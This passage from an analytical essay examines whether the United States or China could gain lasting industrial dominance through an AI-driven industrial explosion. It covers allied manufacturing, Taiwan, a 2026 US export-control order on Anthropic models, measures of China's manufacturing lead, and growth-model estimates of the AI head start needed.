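Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on leading chips, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward, and if its economy doubled every year it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But assuming that every country would lose the same share of its output favors the leader, because a country that lacked one essential machine might make no advanced chips until it had learned to build it.

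Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology would spread to other countries. An American company that sells a new machine abroad keeps the revenue, but the whole country is worse off when foreigners learn how the machine works. To keep the country ahead, the government would have to block sales that made its own citizens richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort. In the version he considers most likely, America and its allies extend their existing controls on AI chips and outgrow authoritarian countries together.

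The last objection is that a group that bands together to outgrow others could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equally rich people could outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their 25 partners. People who foresaw this might never band together. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its own country from splitting. An alliance has no government over it, so the second answer doesn't apply, and the smaller members would have reason to worry about being left behind next.

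Even a bloc that outgrew all others might not be able to dominate its rivals. In an exchange posted under the essay, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet America dominates neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this. He suggested that a bloc with such a large economic lead would eventually develop the technology to disable those weapons, but admitted that this was more speculative.

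### American AI in German factories

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. He starts from the same point as the factory view, which is that abundant AI needs workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. For example, American AI systems might show workers in Germany how to build robots in their existing factories. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany too, so the new industry would remain spread around the world.

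Germany is a convenient example because it is an American ally. By the same reasoning, the best customer for American AI would be China, which has more factories than any other country. The outcome Davidson predicts would therefore help America against China only if the American government lets companies sell AI to Germany but not to China, and if the Germans don't pass on what they learn.

Who would profit depends partly on how many companies sell the AI. A single American seller could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If there were several, competition would lower the price, and the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. One commenter on the essay doubts this, arguing that there would be few sellers and that superintelligent systems would be good at coordinating with each other. The commenter compares them to the Europeans of 1500, who had good ships and prospered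 even though most of the world's labor and materials were elsewhere. But those Europeans also used guns, so their success is weak evidence of what sellers could gain by trade alone. Today's market looks more like Davidson's competitive case, with several American companies selling leading models and Chinese companies offering cheaper ones that are some months behind.

Foreign owners can also collect a factory's profits without controlling it. American shareholders might own a robot factory in Bavaria, but the German government could tax it, regulate it and, in a war, decide what it made. Davidson wonders whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories. That would bring in a lot of income, but the factories abroad would still be subject to their host governments.

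### What the allies can make

In *Underestimating China*, Campbell and Doshi (2025) call for a strategy of "allied scale", in which America and its partners pool their economic, technological and military capacity. Kurt Campbell was deputy secretary of state and Rush Doshi worked on China policy at the White House, both under President Biden. In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi counts ten partners: the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Mexico. Together with the United States, they account for about half of world manufacturing, compared with a third for China. He also puts China's manufacturing capacity at twice America's, which implies that the partners alone make roughly as much as China does.

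They also make things that America would struggle to replace. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan and Germany make many of the best machine tools. Doshi says Japanese and South Korean shipyards are two to three times as productive as American ones. ASML's lithography machines may be the hardest to replace. In their exchange about secrecy, Kokotajlo thought that a company with superintelligent AI could build its own in less than six months, perhaps after hiring away some of ASML's staff. Davidson expected a delay of many months, because companies like ASML keep their secrets on computers with no internet connection and in their employees' heads.

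A coalition with one and a half times China's manufacturing has the same 50% advantage as the larger economy in Davidson's example. But Davidson assumes that the bloc behaves like one economy. Doshi's coalition has ten partners with their own budgets, tariffs and elections, and one of them, the European Union, has 27 members. Doshi called the advantage "entirely theoretical" in a speech, according to Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*.

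### Who would suffer more if trade stopped

Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth, and Ben Vagle, his former student, think Campbell and Doshi overestimate China. In their book *Command of Commerce*, they argue that economic power belongs to the countries whose companies run production, wherever the factories are. They discuss it in the podcast *Steve Brooks and Ben Vagle on U.S.-China Economic Competition* (Gluck, Vagle and colleagues, 2025). By their count, American companies earn 38% of global profits and Chinese companies earn 16%. In high technology, the shares are 56% and about 6%.

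People who hold this view often cite the iPhone. Workers in China assemble it, but Chinese companies supply only 3.8% of its parts by value. American companies supply 32%, South Korean companies 25%, Japanese companies 12% and Taiwanese companies 7%. Workers in China also finish the aluminum case, but they cut it from South Korean metal on Japanese machines in a Taiwanese-owned factory.

Brooks and Vagle modeled what would happen if China invaded Taiwan and other countries cut off trade in response. If America and its allies acted together, China would lose five to 11 times as much as America. The cutoff would disrupt 25% to 50% of China's GDP and 3.5% to 4% of America's. The American figure is for the first day, and Brooks expects it to fall quickly as companies find other suppliers. He thinks that in the long run America and its allies would return to roughly their old growth but China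 would not. But if America acted alone, its short-term losses would be about 70% of China's, mainly because China would lose much less.

These estimates are for today's economy, and an industrial explosion might change them in either direction. An automated China could learn more quickly to make the parts it lacks, but a year of disruption would also set it back further if rivals were doubling their output every year. The profit figures, such as the $600 or so that Apple makes on a $1,000 phone, are less helpful because in a cutoff that money would add no capacity until someone spent it on new plants. Brooks concedes that a huge number of the Japanese cutting machines are now in China, so companies would have to get them out or make new ones. China would keep any machines left behind, although it might struggle to get parts and software for them.

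Both pairs of writers conclude that America needs its allies, though they disagree about how strong China is. Brooks and Vagle also warn against cutting off trade with China too early. Dartmouth's *How Undergraduate Research Reframed the U.S.–China Power Balance* (2025) reports their view that "China can be cut off only once". If America stopped most trade with China in peacetime, it would have little left to threaten China with in a crisis, and China might attack Taiwan before its imported equipment went out of date.

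### Taiwan

Taiwan is the weakest point in any plan that relies on allied factories. The American lead in computing power depends on chips made there, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

China would probably not gain working chip plants by invading Taiwan. The plants need a constant supply of foreign materials, software and replacement machines, and that supply would stop. Brooks also guesses that Taiwan or the United States would quickly get the engineers out. He contrasts this with the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia, which could keep producing after Nazi Germany took it over because nearly everything it needed was nearby.

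But even without working plants, China could hurt the United States by blockading Taiwan so that chips couldn't leave. American data centers would still have the chips they already owned, so America would not lose its lead in computing at once, but it would struggle to add more chips or to equip millions of robots. China would suffer too, since it also buys from Taiwan, but a government that saw a rival about to start an industrial explosion might accept that loss. TSMC, the main Taiwanese chipmaker, is building plants in America, but they reduce the danger only to the extent that they can run without Taiwan.

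### Whether the allies would cooperate

An ally can have the right factories and still decline to use them against China. Carnegie's *Legacy or Liability?* (2025) describes South Korea as reluctant to use its economic and military power to counter China, and warns that allied leaders will stop supporting America if it keeps undermining their trust.

The United States has damaged its relations with allies and partners. Doshi lists higher tariffs on allies, a threat to seize territory from a NATO member, and tariffs on India that exceeded those on China. He thinks the damage can be repaired, since the alliances survived the Vietnam War and the invasion of Iraq, and he notes that in February 2026 Vice President Vance called for a trading bloc of allies to secure critical minerals. His view is reasonable over a decade or two, but it is less reassuring if the important decisions come within a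 few years, because an ally may take years to forget a tariff.

Brooks adds that America cannot press its allies for the best possible trade deals and also expect them to help constrain China. Any effective trade cutoff would need Europe, which American officials tend to dismiss because it can do little militarily in Asia.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company received it at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

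The government was apparently worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner regardless of country. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software over the internet did not count as an export.

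The government soon eased the ban, letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifting the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The ban probably did little economic harm. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI's comparable model remained available and that most European businesses didn't need the very best AI. It also suggests that the government may have wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were readily available. If so, the order is weak evidence that the government planned to keep AI from allies.

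The shutdown still showed them how quickly they could lose access. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026), a former acting secretary of commerce, writes that the order "brands allies as adversaries" and counts 46 countries that are paying for their own AI projects. Access remained uncertain after the order ended. In October the US government dropped a request that American companies not show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the American rules for advanced models were still unpublished, so it was unclear whether companies could share the models with foreign governments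 at all.

This is a serious problem for Davidson's German factory. A decision in Washington could idle a plant overnight after its owner had rebuilt it around American AI. The obvious precaution is a second supplier, and the cheapest ones are Chinese. Davidson recognized that a ban on foreign sales would cost American companies revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

The allies could threaten to retaliate, since the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. AI Frontiers suggests that they use this leverage together. But America can turn off a model in an afternoon, while a halt in deliveries of Dutch lithography machines would slow the production of new chips over months and leave every existing data center running.

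## How large China's manufacturing lead is, and which measures matter

People on all sides of this debate accept that China manufactures more than the United States. Their estimates of China's output range from about 1.6 to about three times US output, and in steel the ratio is over ten. The choice of measure matters because, if output doubled every year, the difference between 1.6 and three would equal almost a year's growth.

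### Value added and gross output

The most common measure is manufacturing value added, the value of what factories sell minus the value of the materials and parts they buy. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) gives the World Bank's shares of the world total: about 28% for China, 17% for the United States, 15% for the eurozone and 5% for Japan. The European Union's share would be somewhat higher than the eurozone's because it also includes Poland, Czechia and Sweden. On these figures, China's value added is about 1.6 times that of the United States, but less than that of the United States, the eurozone and Japan together.

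Gross manufacturing output is the full value of what factories sell, with bought-in parts counted again at each stage. In 2020, China had nearly 35% of the world total and the United States around 12%, a lead of almost three to one, according to OECD data cited in SCSP's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025). In *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* (2025), Baldwin used data that run to 2022. By then, China's share had fallen by almost a percentage point and the US share had risen by nearly half a point, but China still made more than the next eight countries combined.

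To see why the two measures differ, suppose a Chinese steelmaker sells $40 of tubing to a frame shop. The frame shop sells the frame for $70 to a bicycle company, which sells the finished bicycle for $100. The three companies' gross output is their total sales, $210. If we ignore what the steelmaker paid for ore, they have added $40, $30 and $30 of value, a total of $100, which is the price of the bicycle. Now suppose an American drug company buys $10 of chemicals and makes pills that it sells for $110. It has also added $100 of value, but its gross output is only $110. The two industries are the same size by value added, but the Chinese one is almost twice as large by gross output.

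Gross output exaggerates the size of an industry with many separate suppliers, because it counts a part such as tubing again each time a company sells a product containing it. Value added avoids this double counting, but it rises with anything that lets a company charge more, including a patent or a brand. If a drug company's patent ran out, its value added would fall even if it made just as many pills.

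Some American manufacturing value added may not come from factories. Companies like Apple and Nvidia design products and pay others to make them. In *Unraveling China's Productivity Paradox*, Shan (2025), who runs an Asian private equity firm, says American statisticians count such companies as manufacturers and Chinese statisticians do not. He puts their share of American manufacturing value added at 12% to 15%. Excluding them would raise China's lead from 1.6 times to about 1.9 times. He also gives a correction of 30% to 40% for all production outsourced abroad, but that figure is best read as an upper limit because American agencies have not treated these companies consistently.

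### Exchange rates and prices

Both measures depend on the exchange rate, because statisticians have to convert China's output from renminbi into dollars. *The Renminbi Appears to be Undervalued by 30 Percent* (Setser, 2026) explains that the International Monetary Fund's method implies an undervaluation of 21%. Setser prefers 30% because he thinks China understates its surplus with the rest of the world. If the renminbi rose by either amount and nothing else changed, China's lead in value added would grow from 1.6 times to between 2.0 and 2.2 times. China's central bank sees less undervaluation and attributes the growth in the country's trade to industrial competitiveness, according to Yicai's *PBOC’s View on the RMB Exchange Rate*.

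Even at a fair exchange rate, the same product can cost much less in China. Shan reports that a ton of cement sells for $148 in the United States and $55 in China, so a Chinese ton counts for just over a third as much in the statistics. Tariffs keep American steel prices 75% above international prices. A Tesla Model 3 costs 24% to 32% less in China than in America.

These low prices have also hidden much of China's manufacturing growth. Baldwin (2026), in *China's Phantom Deindustrialisation*, notes that manufacturing fell from about 32% of China's GDP in the mid-2000s to under 25%. But between 2005 and 2025, the real quantity produced rose more than sixfold, while the price of manufactured goods fell 46% relative to other Chinese prices. Relative prices fell partly because productivity rose and partly because of ruinous competition among Chinese companies. Baldwin adds that manufacturing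 has grown no faster than the rest of China's economy since the mid-2010s, so the country is not becoming more industrial.

### The forecast of 45% by 2030

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) projects that China will have 45% of world manufacturing value added by 2030, about four times the United States' 11%, as reported in ITIF's *A New Study Finds the US Share of Global Manufacturing Will Fall* (2025). Only Britain at the start of the Industrial Revolution and the United States just after the Second World War have been so dominant, according to a commentary in Asia Times.

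The projection that China's share of world manufacturing will rise from 28% to 45% in five years looks far too high. China's manufacturing would have to grow about 16% a year faster than everyone else's. Its share was also 28% in 2023, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, so it has barely moved since. Its share by quantity may have risen more, because Chinese prices were falling.

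The economist Michael Pettis doubts that the rest of the world could absorb the goods China would make if its economy grew by 4% to 5% a year for a decade. In *What Will It Take for China's GDP to Grow at 4–5 Percent*, Pettis (2023) estimated that such growth would raise China's share of world manufacturing from 31% to 36% if manufacturing kept its share of China's GDP, or to 39% if that share rose slightly. Even this would require other countries to let manufacturing shrink as a share of their own economies, and the United States, the European Union and India were all trying to increase it.

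Others expect China's share to fall. The Oman Observer commentary *The rise and coming fall of Chinese manufacturing* (2024) compares China with Japan, whose share fell from 22% in 1992 to 5% in 2022. It notes that migrant workers make up 80% of China's manufacturing workforce, and that their median age rose from 34 in 2008 to 43 in 2023. *China Cannot Remain the World's Factory. What Comes Next?* (Jin, 2026) argues that over the next few decades China needs to export industrial and technological capabilities instead of being the world's factory. If Chinese companies did that by building plants abroad, the output would count toward other countries' totals.

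These are good reasons to doubt a share of 45% in an ordinary economy. Like Guo and Xu's point about weak demand, they would matter much less in an industrial explosion, when robots could replace the aging workers. Forecasts that China's share will fall therefore mostly apply to a world without such an explosion.

### Tons, vehicles and workers

Counting physical goods avoids the problem of price differences between countries. China makes about a billion tons of steel a year, more than half the world's total and about 12 times as much as the United States. It also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds about three times as many motor vehicles. By value, China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools and the United States makes roughly a tenth. More than 100 million people work in manufacturing in China, and fewer than 13 million do in the United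 States.

China's lead varies a lot by product. Baldwin found that in 2022 China made over half of the world's textiles by value but less than 20% of the world's furniture. It made about a quarter of vehicles and their parts, well below its share of all manufacturing, although the data end just before the surge in Chinese electric cars.

Shan compared output per worker in five industries: shipbuilding, steel, electric vehicles, solar panels and cement. On average, a Chinese worker produced 2.4 times as much physical output as an American one, but only 1.2 times as much value added. Tesla offers the clearest comparison because it makes the same two models in both countries. In 2024 its Shanghai plant built a million cars with 20,000 workers, while its California plant built 464,000 with 22,000.

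These five industries can't be typical. If Chinese workers were 2.4 times as productive as American workers in every industry, China's eight-to-one advantage in workers would give it about 19 times America's output, and no overall measure comes close. Shan could include only industries that report physical output, and for steel he left out the scrap-melting mills that make two-thirds of American steel. But his comparison is good evidence that value added understates how much China makes in heavy industry.

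### Indexes of national power

Political scientists have tried to combine several of these quantities into one number. The best-known index, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), averages a country's share of the world total in six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with 10% of the world total in three of them and 20% in the other three would score 0.15.

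China scores well above the United States on this index, but so did the Soviet Union in the 1980s, shortly before it collapsed. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* concludes that the index either underestimates the United States or overestimates China and the Soviet Union. The index is also a poor guide to an industrial explosion, because three of its six parts count people. Steel and energy would still matter once machines did the work, but the number of city dwellers or soldiers would matter much less.

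Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, objects to all measures of gross size. A large population produces a lot, but its government also has to police, protect and serve it, which uses up much of the output that could otherwise go toward competing with other states. Beckley tries to measure what is left over, using GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough proxy. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous one scores a quarter as much.

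Multiplying GDP by output per person reverses the ranking and puts the United States ahead of China. The United States has about 25% of world GDP and China about 18%, and the average American produces nearly six times as much as the average Chinese person. Multiplying the two ratios gives the United States a lead of about eight to one.

Beckley's formula is a poor guide to how much China has left over to invest, though he is right that output a country has to consume can't build factories. According to Pettis, China invests 42% to 44% of its GDP, compared with 18% to 20% in a typical advanced economy, so supporting 1.4 billion people has not stopped it from investing a much larger share. Supporting them would also take a shrinking share of output if robots made output grow much faster than the population. Beckley's objection is stronger for a long war fought with today's economies, in which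 both sides would have to use limited production to feed and protect their people.

### The sectors that would have to grow

Binder's maximum growth rate is for an economy weighted toward heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind this estimate, calculates which mix of sectors would grow fastest with current American production methods.

| Sector | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy | Increase in share |
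|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 times |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 times |

Together these six sectors would grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change as the economy did. The increases are more informative, and machinery's is by far the largest.

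A country's total manufacturing output is therefore only a rough guide, since it includes processed food, medicines and clothes. A better measure would cover only construction, machinery and metals. China's lead in metals is very large, as the steel figures show. It also makes about 20 times as much cement as the United States, which suggests a large lead in construction. However, much of that cement went into apartment buildings during a property boom that has since ended.

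Machinery is probably the most important comparison, because it would have to expand the most. A country with 12 times its rival's steel can't use all of it to build factories if it has only three or four times as many machine tools. The extra steel would help later, once there were enough machines to work it.

Investment, meaning spending on new buildings and equipment, gives another rough comparison. Pettis puts China's share of world investment at 32%. If the United States invests at the usual rate for an advanced economy, its share is just under a fifth, and China's lead is about 1.7 to one. These figures are in dollars, so they understate how much China gets for its money. They also include imported machines, which a country might be unable to buy in a conflict.

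The fairest single estimate of China's lead in the capacity an industrial explosion would need seems to be between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The dollar measures give a little under 2 to 1 before any correction for prices, and machine tools give a little over 3 to 1. A lead of 12 to 1 applies only to steel and similar materials.

### Idle factories, foreign parts and quality

All these figures measure what factories produce, so they leave out idle capacity. China has built many factories that its customers don't need. SCSP reports that net lending to Chinese manufacturing was $63 billion in 2019 and more than ten times that in the first nine months of 2023. Pettis says weak demand was already holding the sector back, so more investment meant more excess capacity. *How to Reduce Chinese Overcapacity*, a Project Syndicate article written from Beijing, calls foreign concern about overcapacity excessive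 and says looser fiscal and monetary policy would reduce the problem.

An industrial explosion could put idle plants to use, so China's spare capacity is a reason to raise estimates of its lead, but probably only slightly. Official surveys show manufacturers in both China and the United States using about three-quarters of their capacity. Some of China's idle plants are also old, or make products it already has in abundance, such as cement and solar panels.

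Foreign parts are a reason to discount China's lead mainly when it is measured by gross output, which counts an imported engine as part of the aircraft's value. Value added already subtracts the engine. China also depends less on foreign suppliers than its reputation as an assembler suggests. Baldwin describes it as a relatively closed economy that is its own best customer. An earlier Baldwin column, *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower*, found that American manufacturers relied on Chinese parts and materials far more than the reverse.

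A small import can still be essential. CSIS notes that China's first large passenger jet, the C919, relies heavily on parts from the United States and other countries, and that Chinese chipmakers still import critical equipment. If those imports stopped, China would lose much more than their price, because the rest of the production line can't run without them. Exporting a wide range of products reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. China was the largest exporter in nearly 60% of product categories in 2024, according to Oxford Economics' *China up the value chain and deeper into export markets* (2026), but the remaining categories include some of the hardest machines to replace.

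The average Chinese factory is much less advanced than the famous ones. According to an index from a Chinese state-affiliated institute, cited by SCSP, only 37% of manufacturers had reached a basic level of digitalization in 2022, and 4% had reached the leading edge. These figures are weak evidence about the gap between China and the US, because American companies have also struggled to adopt new methods and SCSP gives no equivalent figures for them. Having many backward factories might even help China at first, because they have more to gain from AI. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of what AI could do for existing factories depends partly on bringing ordinary firms up to the level of the best.

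## How much head start offsets a smaller industrial base

If China has two to three times America's capacity in the industries that would matter most, America could still overtake it by automating earlier. The head start America would need depends mainly on how fast an automated economy grows. At a plausible growth rate, it would need 14 to 22 months, which is longer than most estimates of the current American lead in AI. Even with that head start, America might remain the smaller industrial power for six years or more before overtaking China.

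### Turning time into size

Suppose the smaller country starts with an output of 1 and its rival with an output of R. The smaller country automates first and grows at a rate g for H years, while the rival's output stays the same. The smaller country's output is then e^(gH), and it draws level when this equals R. That happens when

H = ln(R) / g

Here ln(R) is the natural logarithm of R, which rises by 0.69 each time R doubles. The smaller country therefore needs a head start of one doubling time to match a rival twice as large, and two doubling times to match a rival four times as large. Once the rival has also automated and grows at the same rate, the ratio between them stops changing, so the smaller country gets ahead and stays ahead only if its head start is longer than H.

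The table below uses two growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*: 0.59 a year for machines that stop only for maintenance, and 0.95 a year for machines that never stop.

| China's lead over the United States | Head start needed at 0.59 a year | Head start needed at 0.95 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 to 1 (value added, 28% against 17%) | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2 to 1 | 14 months | 9 months |
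| 2.9 to 1 (gross output, 35% against 12%) | 22 months | 14 months |
| 12 to 1 (steel) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

American models are four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, or perhaps ten months if we count unreleased models. At the lower growth rate, even ten months would only just be enough on value added, the measure on which America compares best with China. A country slow to turn its AI into self-expanding factories would also lose part of its lead. If Chinese industry grew by an ordinary 5% a year in the meantime, America would need about another month to catch a rival twice its size.

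Faster growth would help America a lot. Binder thinks production methods designed around robots would speed up growth considerably, and he later estimated a doubling time of four to eight months. If that is right, a lead as long as America's present one could make up for an industrial base half the size of its rival's.

### Where the growth rate comes from

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel America would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

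To see how the calculation works, suppose an economy makes only one product. Making $100 of it a year uses up $50 of materials and wears out $10 of machines, which leaves $40 for new machines. If it takes $80 of machines to produce $100 a year, the extra $40 increases capacity by half, so the economy can grow 50% a year. Binder does the same calculation for nearly 400 industries at once, using a computer to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

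In the May 2026 version of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder begins with free labor and adds the complications one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Yearly growth rate at today's working hours | Yearly growth rate around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor from robots and AI | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Costlier mining and replacing fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 |
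| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| One estimate of consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The rate of 0.59 assumes that people consume nothing. At a rate of 0.32, offsetting a rival twice as large would require a head start of 26 months instead of 14.

The cost of robots and computers also matters more than Binder's essay suggests. In the technical series, a tenfold increase in that cost cuts the around-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. A country with excellent AI but expensive robots would grow much more slowly than one with equally good AI and cheaper robots.

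All these figures are conditional on full automation. The person who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely one is. That seems right, and it also applies to the head starts calculated from his work.

### The slow opening years

Today's economy would need years to reach its maximum growth rate, and a simple model from Binder's series shows part of the reason. The old economy carries on as before but sends an amount I each year to a new sector of robots and automated factories, which reinvests everything it makes. If the new sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

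K = (I / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If that takes capital worth v years of the old economy's output, and the old economy invests a share s of its output in the new sector, the time needed is

t = (1 / g) × ln(1 + vg / s)

For the United States, this gives about five years if s is 13%, roughly the share of GDP that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and about twelve years if s is only 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because most of the investment soon comes from the new sector itself.

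Starting size matters only logarithmically, in that each halving of yearly investment delays the new sector by at most one doubling time. China invests about 1.7 times as much as America in dollars, and at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, that advantage equals a head start of at most 11 months.

In the first few years, the rival's larger industrial base counts almost in full. For the first 14 months, the old economy adds more to the new sector than the sector adds to itself, so the number of robots depends mainly on what existing factories can supply. If v is three, which is roughly right for America, and s is 13%, the new sector adds only about 17% to the country's output in its first two years. An economy already growing at 0.59 a year would more than triple in that time.

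The simple model still treats every dollar of investment as equally useful, though money meant for houses can't immediately buy machine tools. Binder therefore modeled the change industry by industry, using a 71-sector version of the tables. An imaginary planner decides what to build and must keep people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals start out scarce, so the planner expands them first, and their output doubles within months. Energy grows slowest because power plants take a lot of capital and the sector is already large. With machines running today's hours, energy output doubles after 4.3 years, doubles again 1.9 years later and a third time 1.5 years after that.

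Tearing down or converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most of this capital is either housing or in use making things that people need. This makes it less likely that a country could get through the opening years quickly by converting its factories, unless those factories were idle.

Suppose now that both countries follow this path and the rival starts out twice as large. The date on which the smaller country draws level in energy output depends on its head start:

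| Head start | Smaller country draws level |
|---|---|
| 4.3 years | 4.3 years after it starts |
| 1.9 years | 6.2 years after it starts |
| 1.5 years | 7.7 years after it starts |
| Less than 1.3 years | Never |

With a head start of a year and a half, the smaller country has less than doubled its output when the rival begins to automate. It is still behind, but it reaches the period of fast growth first and gains ground until the rival gets there too. The formula can therefore be right about who eventually leads but misleading about the first several years.

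Some bottlenecks may not appear in the model. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that production of advanced chips might be hard to double every year, regardless of spending. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that building more plants at once can make up for long lead times. But he said that a broad sector could hide such a bottleneck, and that he had not looked into it in detail. If chips were the limit, the size of each country's steel and machinery industries would matter less.

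### Whether China would get through these years faster

China already makes far more metal than America and several times as many machine tools, the goods that are scarcest at the start, so it might need less time to reach fast growth. Each year it saved would add a year to the head start America needed, as long as the estimate of China's size did not already include the extra machinery. If China were twice as large overall and needed two fewer years to reach fast growth, America would need a head start of over three years.

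No one appears to have modeled the transition using Chinese tables. Binder told a reader that he could not find reliable Chinese data, but expected China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's because its economy uses more labor. Robots can replace the workers in an industry with many workers and few machines, which leaves less other equipment to copy. Similarly, Binder found that older American methods, which used more labor and less machinery, would allow faster growth today if robots did the work.

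He did calculate maximum growth rates for 18 rich countries. Without Ireland and Britain, whose figures look unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France. In this less detailed data, America's rate is 0.54 and Japan's is 0.50. Germany and Japan are both below America, so being good at manufacturing evidently does not guarantee a high maximum rate. But these rates are for economies that already have the best mix of industries, so they leave out China's most likely advantage, starting closer to that mix.

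A Chinese version of the transition model would test this. If energy output doubled in two or three years instead of four, the case for China would be much stronger. If it still took about four, most of China's advantage would be the difference in size that the formula already includes. Even imperfect data would show whether the difference was a few months or a few years.

### When one country grows faster

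So far, both countries have had the same maximum growth rate. If the smaller one grows faster, it catches up even without a head start, after

ln(R) / (difference in growth rates)

If America ran its machines around the clock and grew at 0.59 a year while China kept today's hours and grew at 0.45, America would catch up in value added in about 3.6 years. Catching up with a rival twice its size would take five years. But China could adopt longer hours too, and its factories have no obvious reason to leave robots idle at night.

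Construction speed is more likely to cause a lasting difference. A building's materials sit idle for about half the construction time on average, since some arrive late in the project. Other things being equal, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.66 a year if factories take one year to build and 0.59 if they take two, which is roughly the current difference in construction time between China and the West. At those rates, China would erase a 25% American lead in a little over three years. Robots that build factories might shrink the difference, especially if most of it comes from slow Western construction rather than slow permits.

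Even if a head start puts the smaller country in front, its lead may be temporary if the rival grows faster. Suppose America automated two years before a rival twice its size, and America grew at 0.45 a year. It would be 23% ahead when the rival began automating. If the rival then grew at 0.59 a year, it would retake the lead within 18 months.

At ordinary growth rates, catching up takes much longer. RAND simulations of 2025 to 2045 suggest that an economy that embraced AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that used AI only as a tool. With that advantage over China, America would need 13 years to catch up on value added and 28 on gross output, so a lead of a few months in AI would make almost no difference.

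### How much each country reinvests

A country's growth rate is roughly its maximum rate multiplied by the share of output it reinvests. In one of Binder's examples, two countries of equal size have the same maximum rate of 0.80 a year, but one reinvests all of its output and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

Suppose China still reinvested four-fifths of its output after both countries had automated, while America reinvested half. With a maximum rate of 0.59, America would need a head start of 28 months to draw level with a rival twice its size, and America would fall behind again once China had automated.

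America would probably reinvest much more of its output than it does now, because the returns would be so high. Economists usually estimate the best savings rate from how patient people are and how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that common estimates imply reinvesting at least about half of output if people are patient, though fear of war or catastrophe could make them less willing to wait. Binder thinks rivalry would push the share higher, since any country that invested less would soon have a much smaller economy. When one reader of the series asked who would want all this output, given that consumers need only so many goods, another replied that spending on an arms race has no limit.

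In the opening years, though, an extremely high savings rate would help a country very little. Binder modeled the transition with machines working around the clock and new capital taking half a year to come into use. Energy output doubled in 5.3 years if the country reinvested 30% of its output, and in 4.3 years if it reinvested 50%. Reinvesting more than 70% made no further difference, because the machinery and metals industries were already expanding as fast as they could. An authoritarian government that held consumption down would have a real advantage over a country that saved 30%, but hardly any over one that saved half. Its advantage would grow later, when machinery was no longer scarce.

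### If growth speeds up or slows down

Davidson expects growth to accelerate, and this changes what happens after one country passes the other. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he illustrates this with the equation

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

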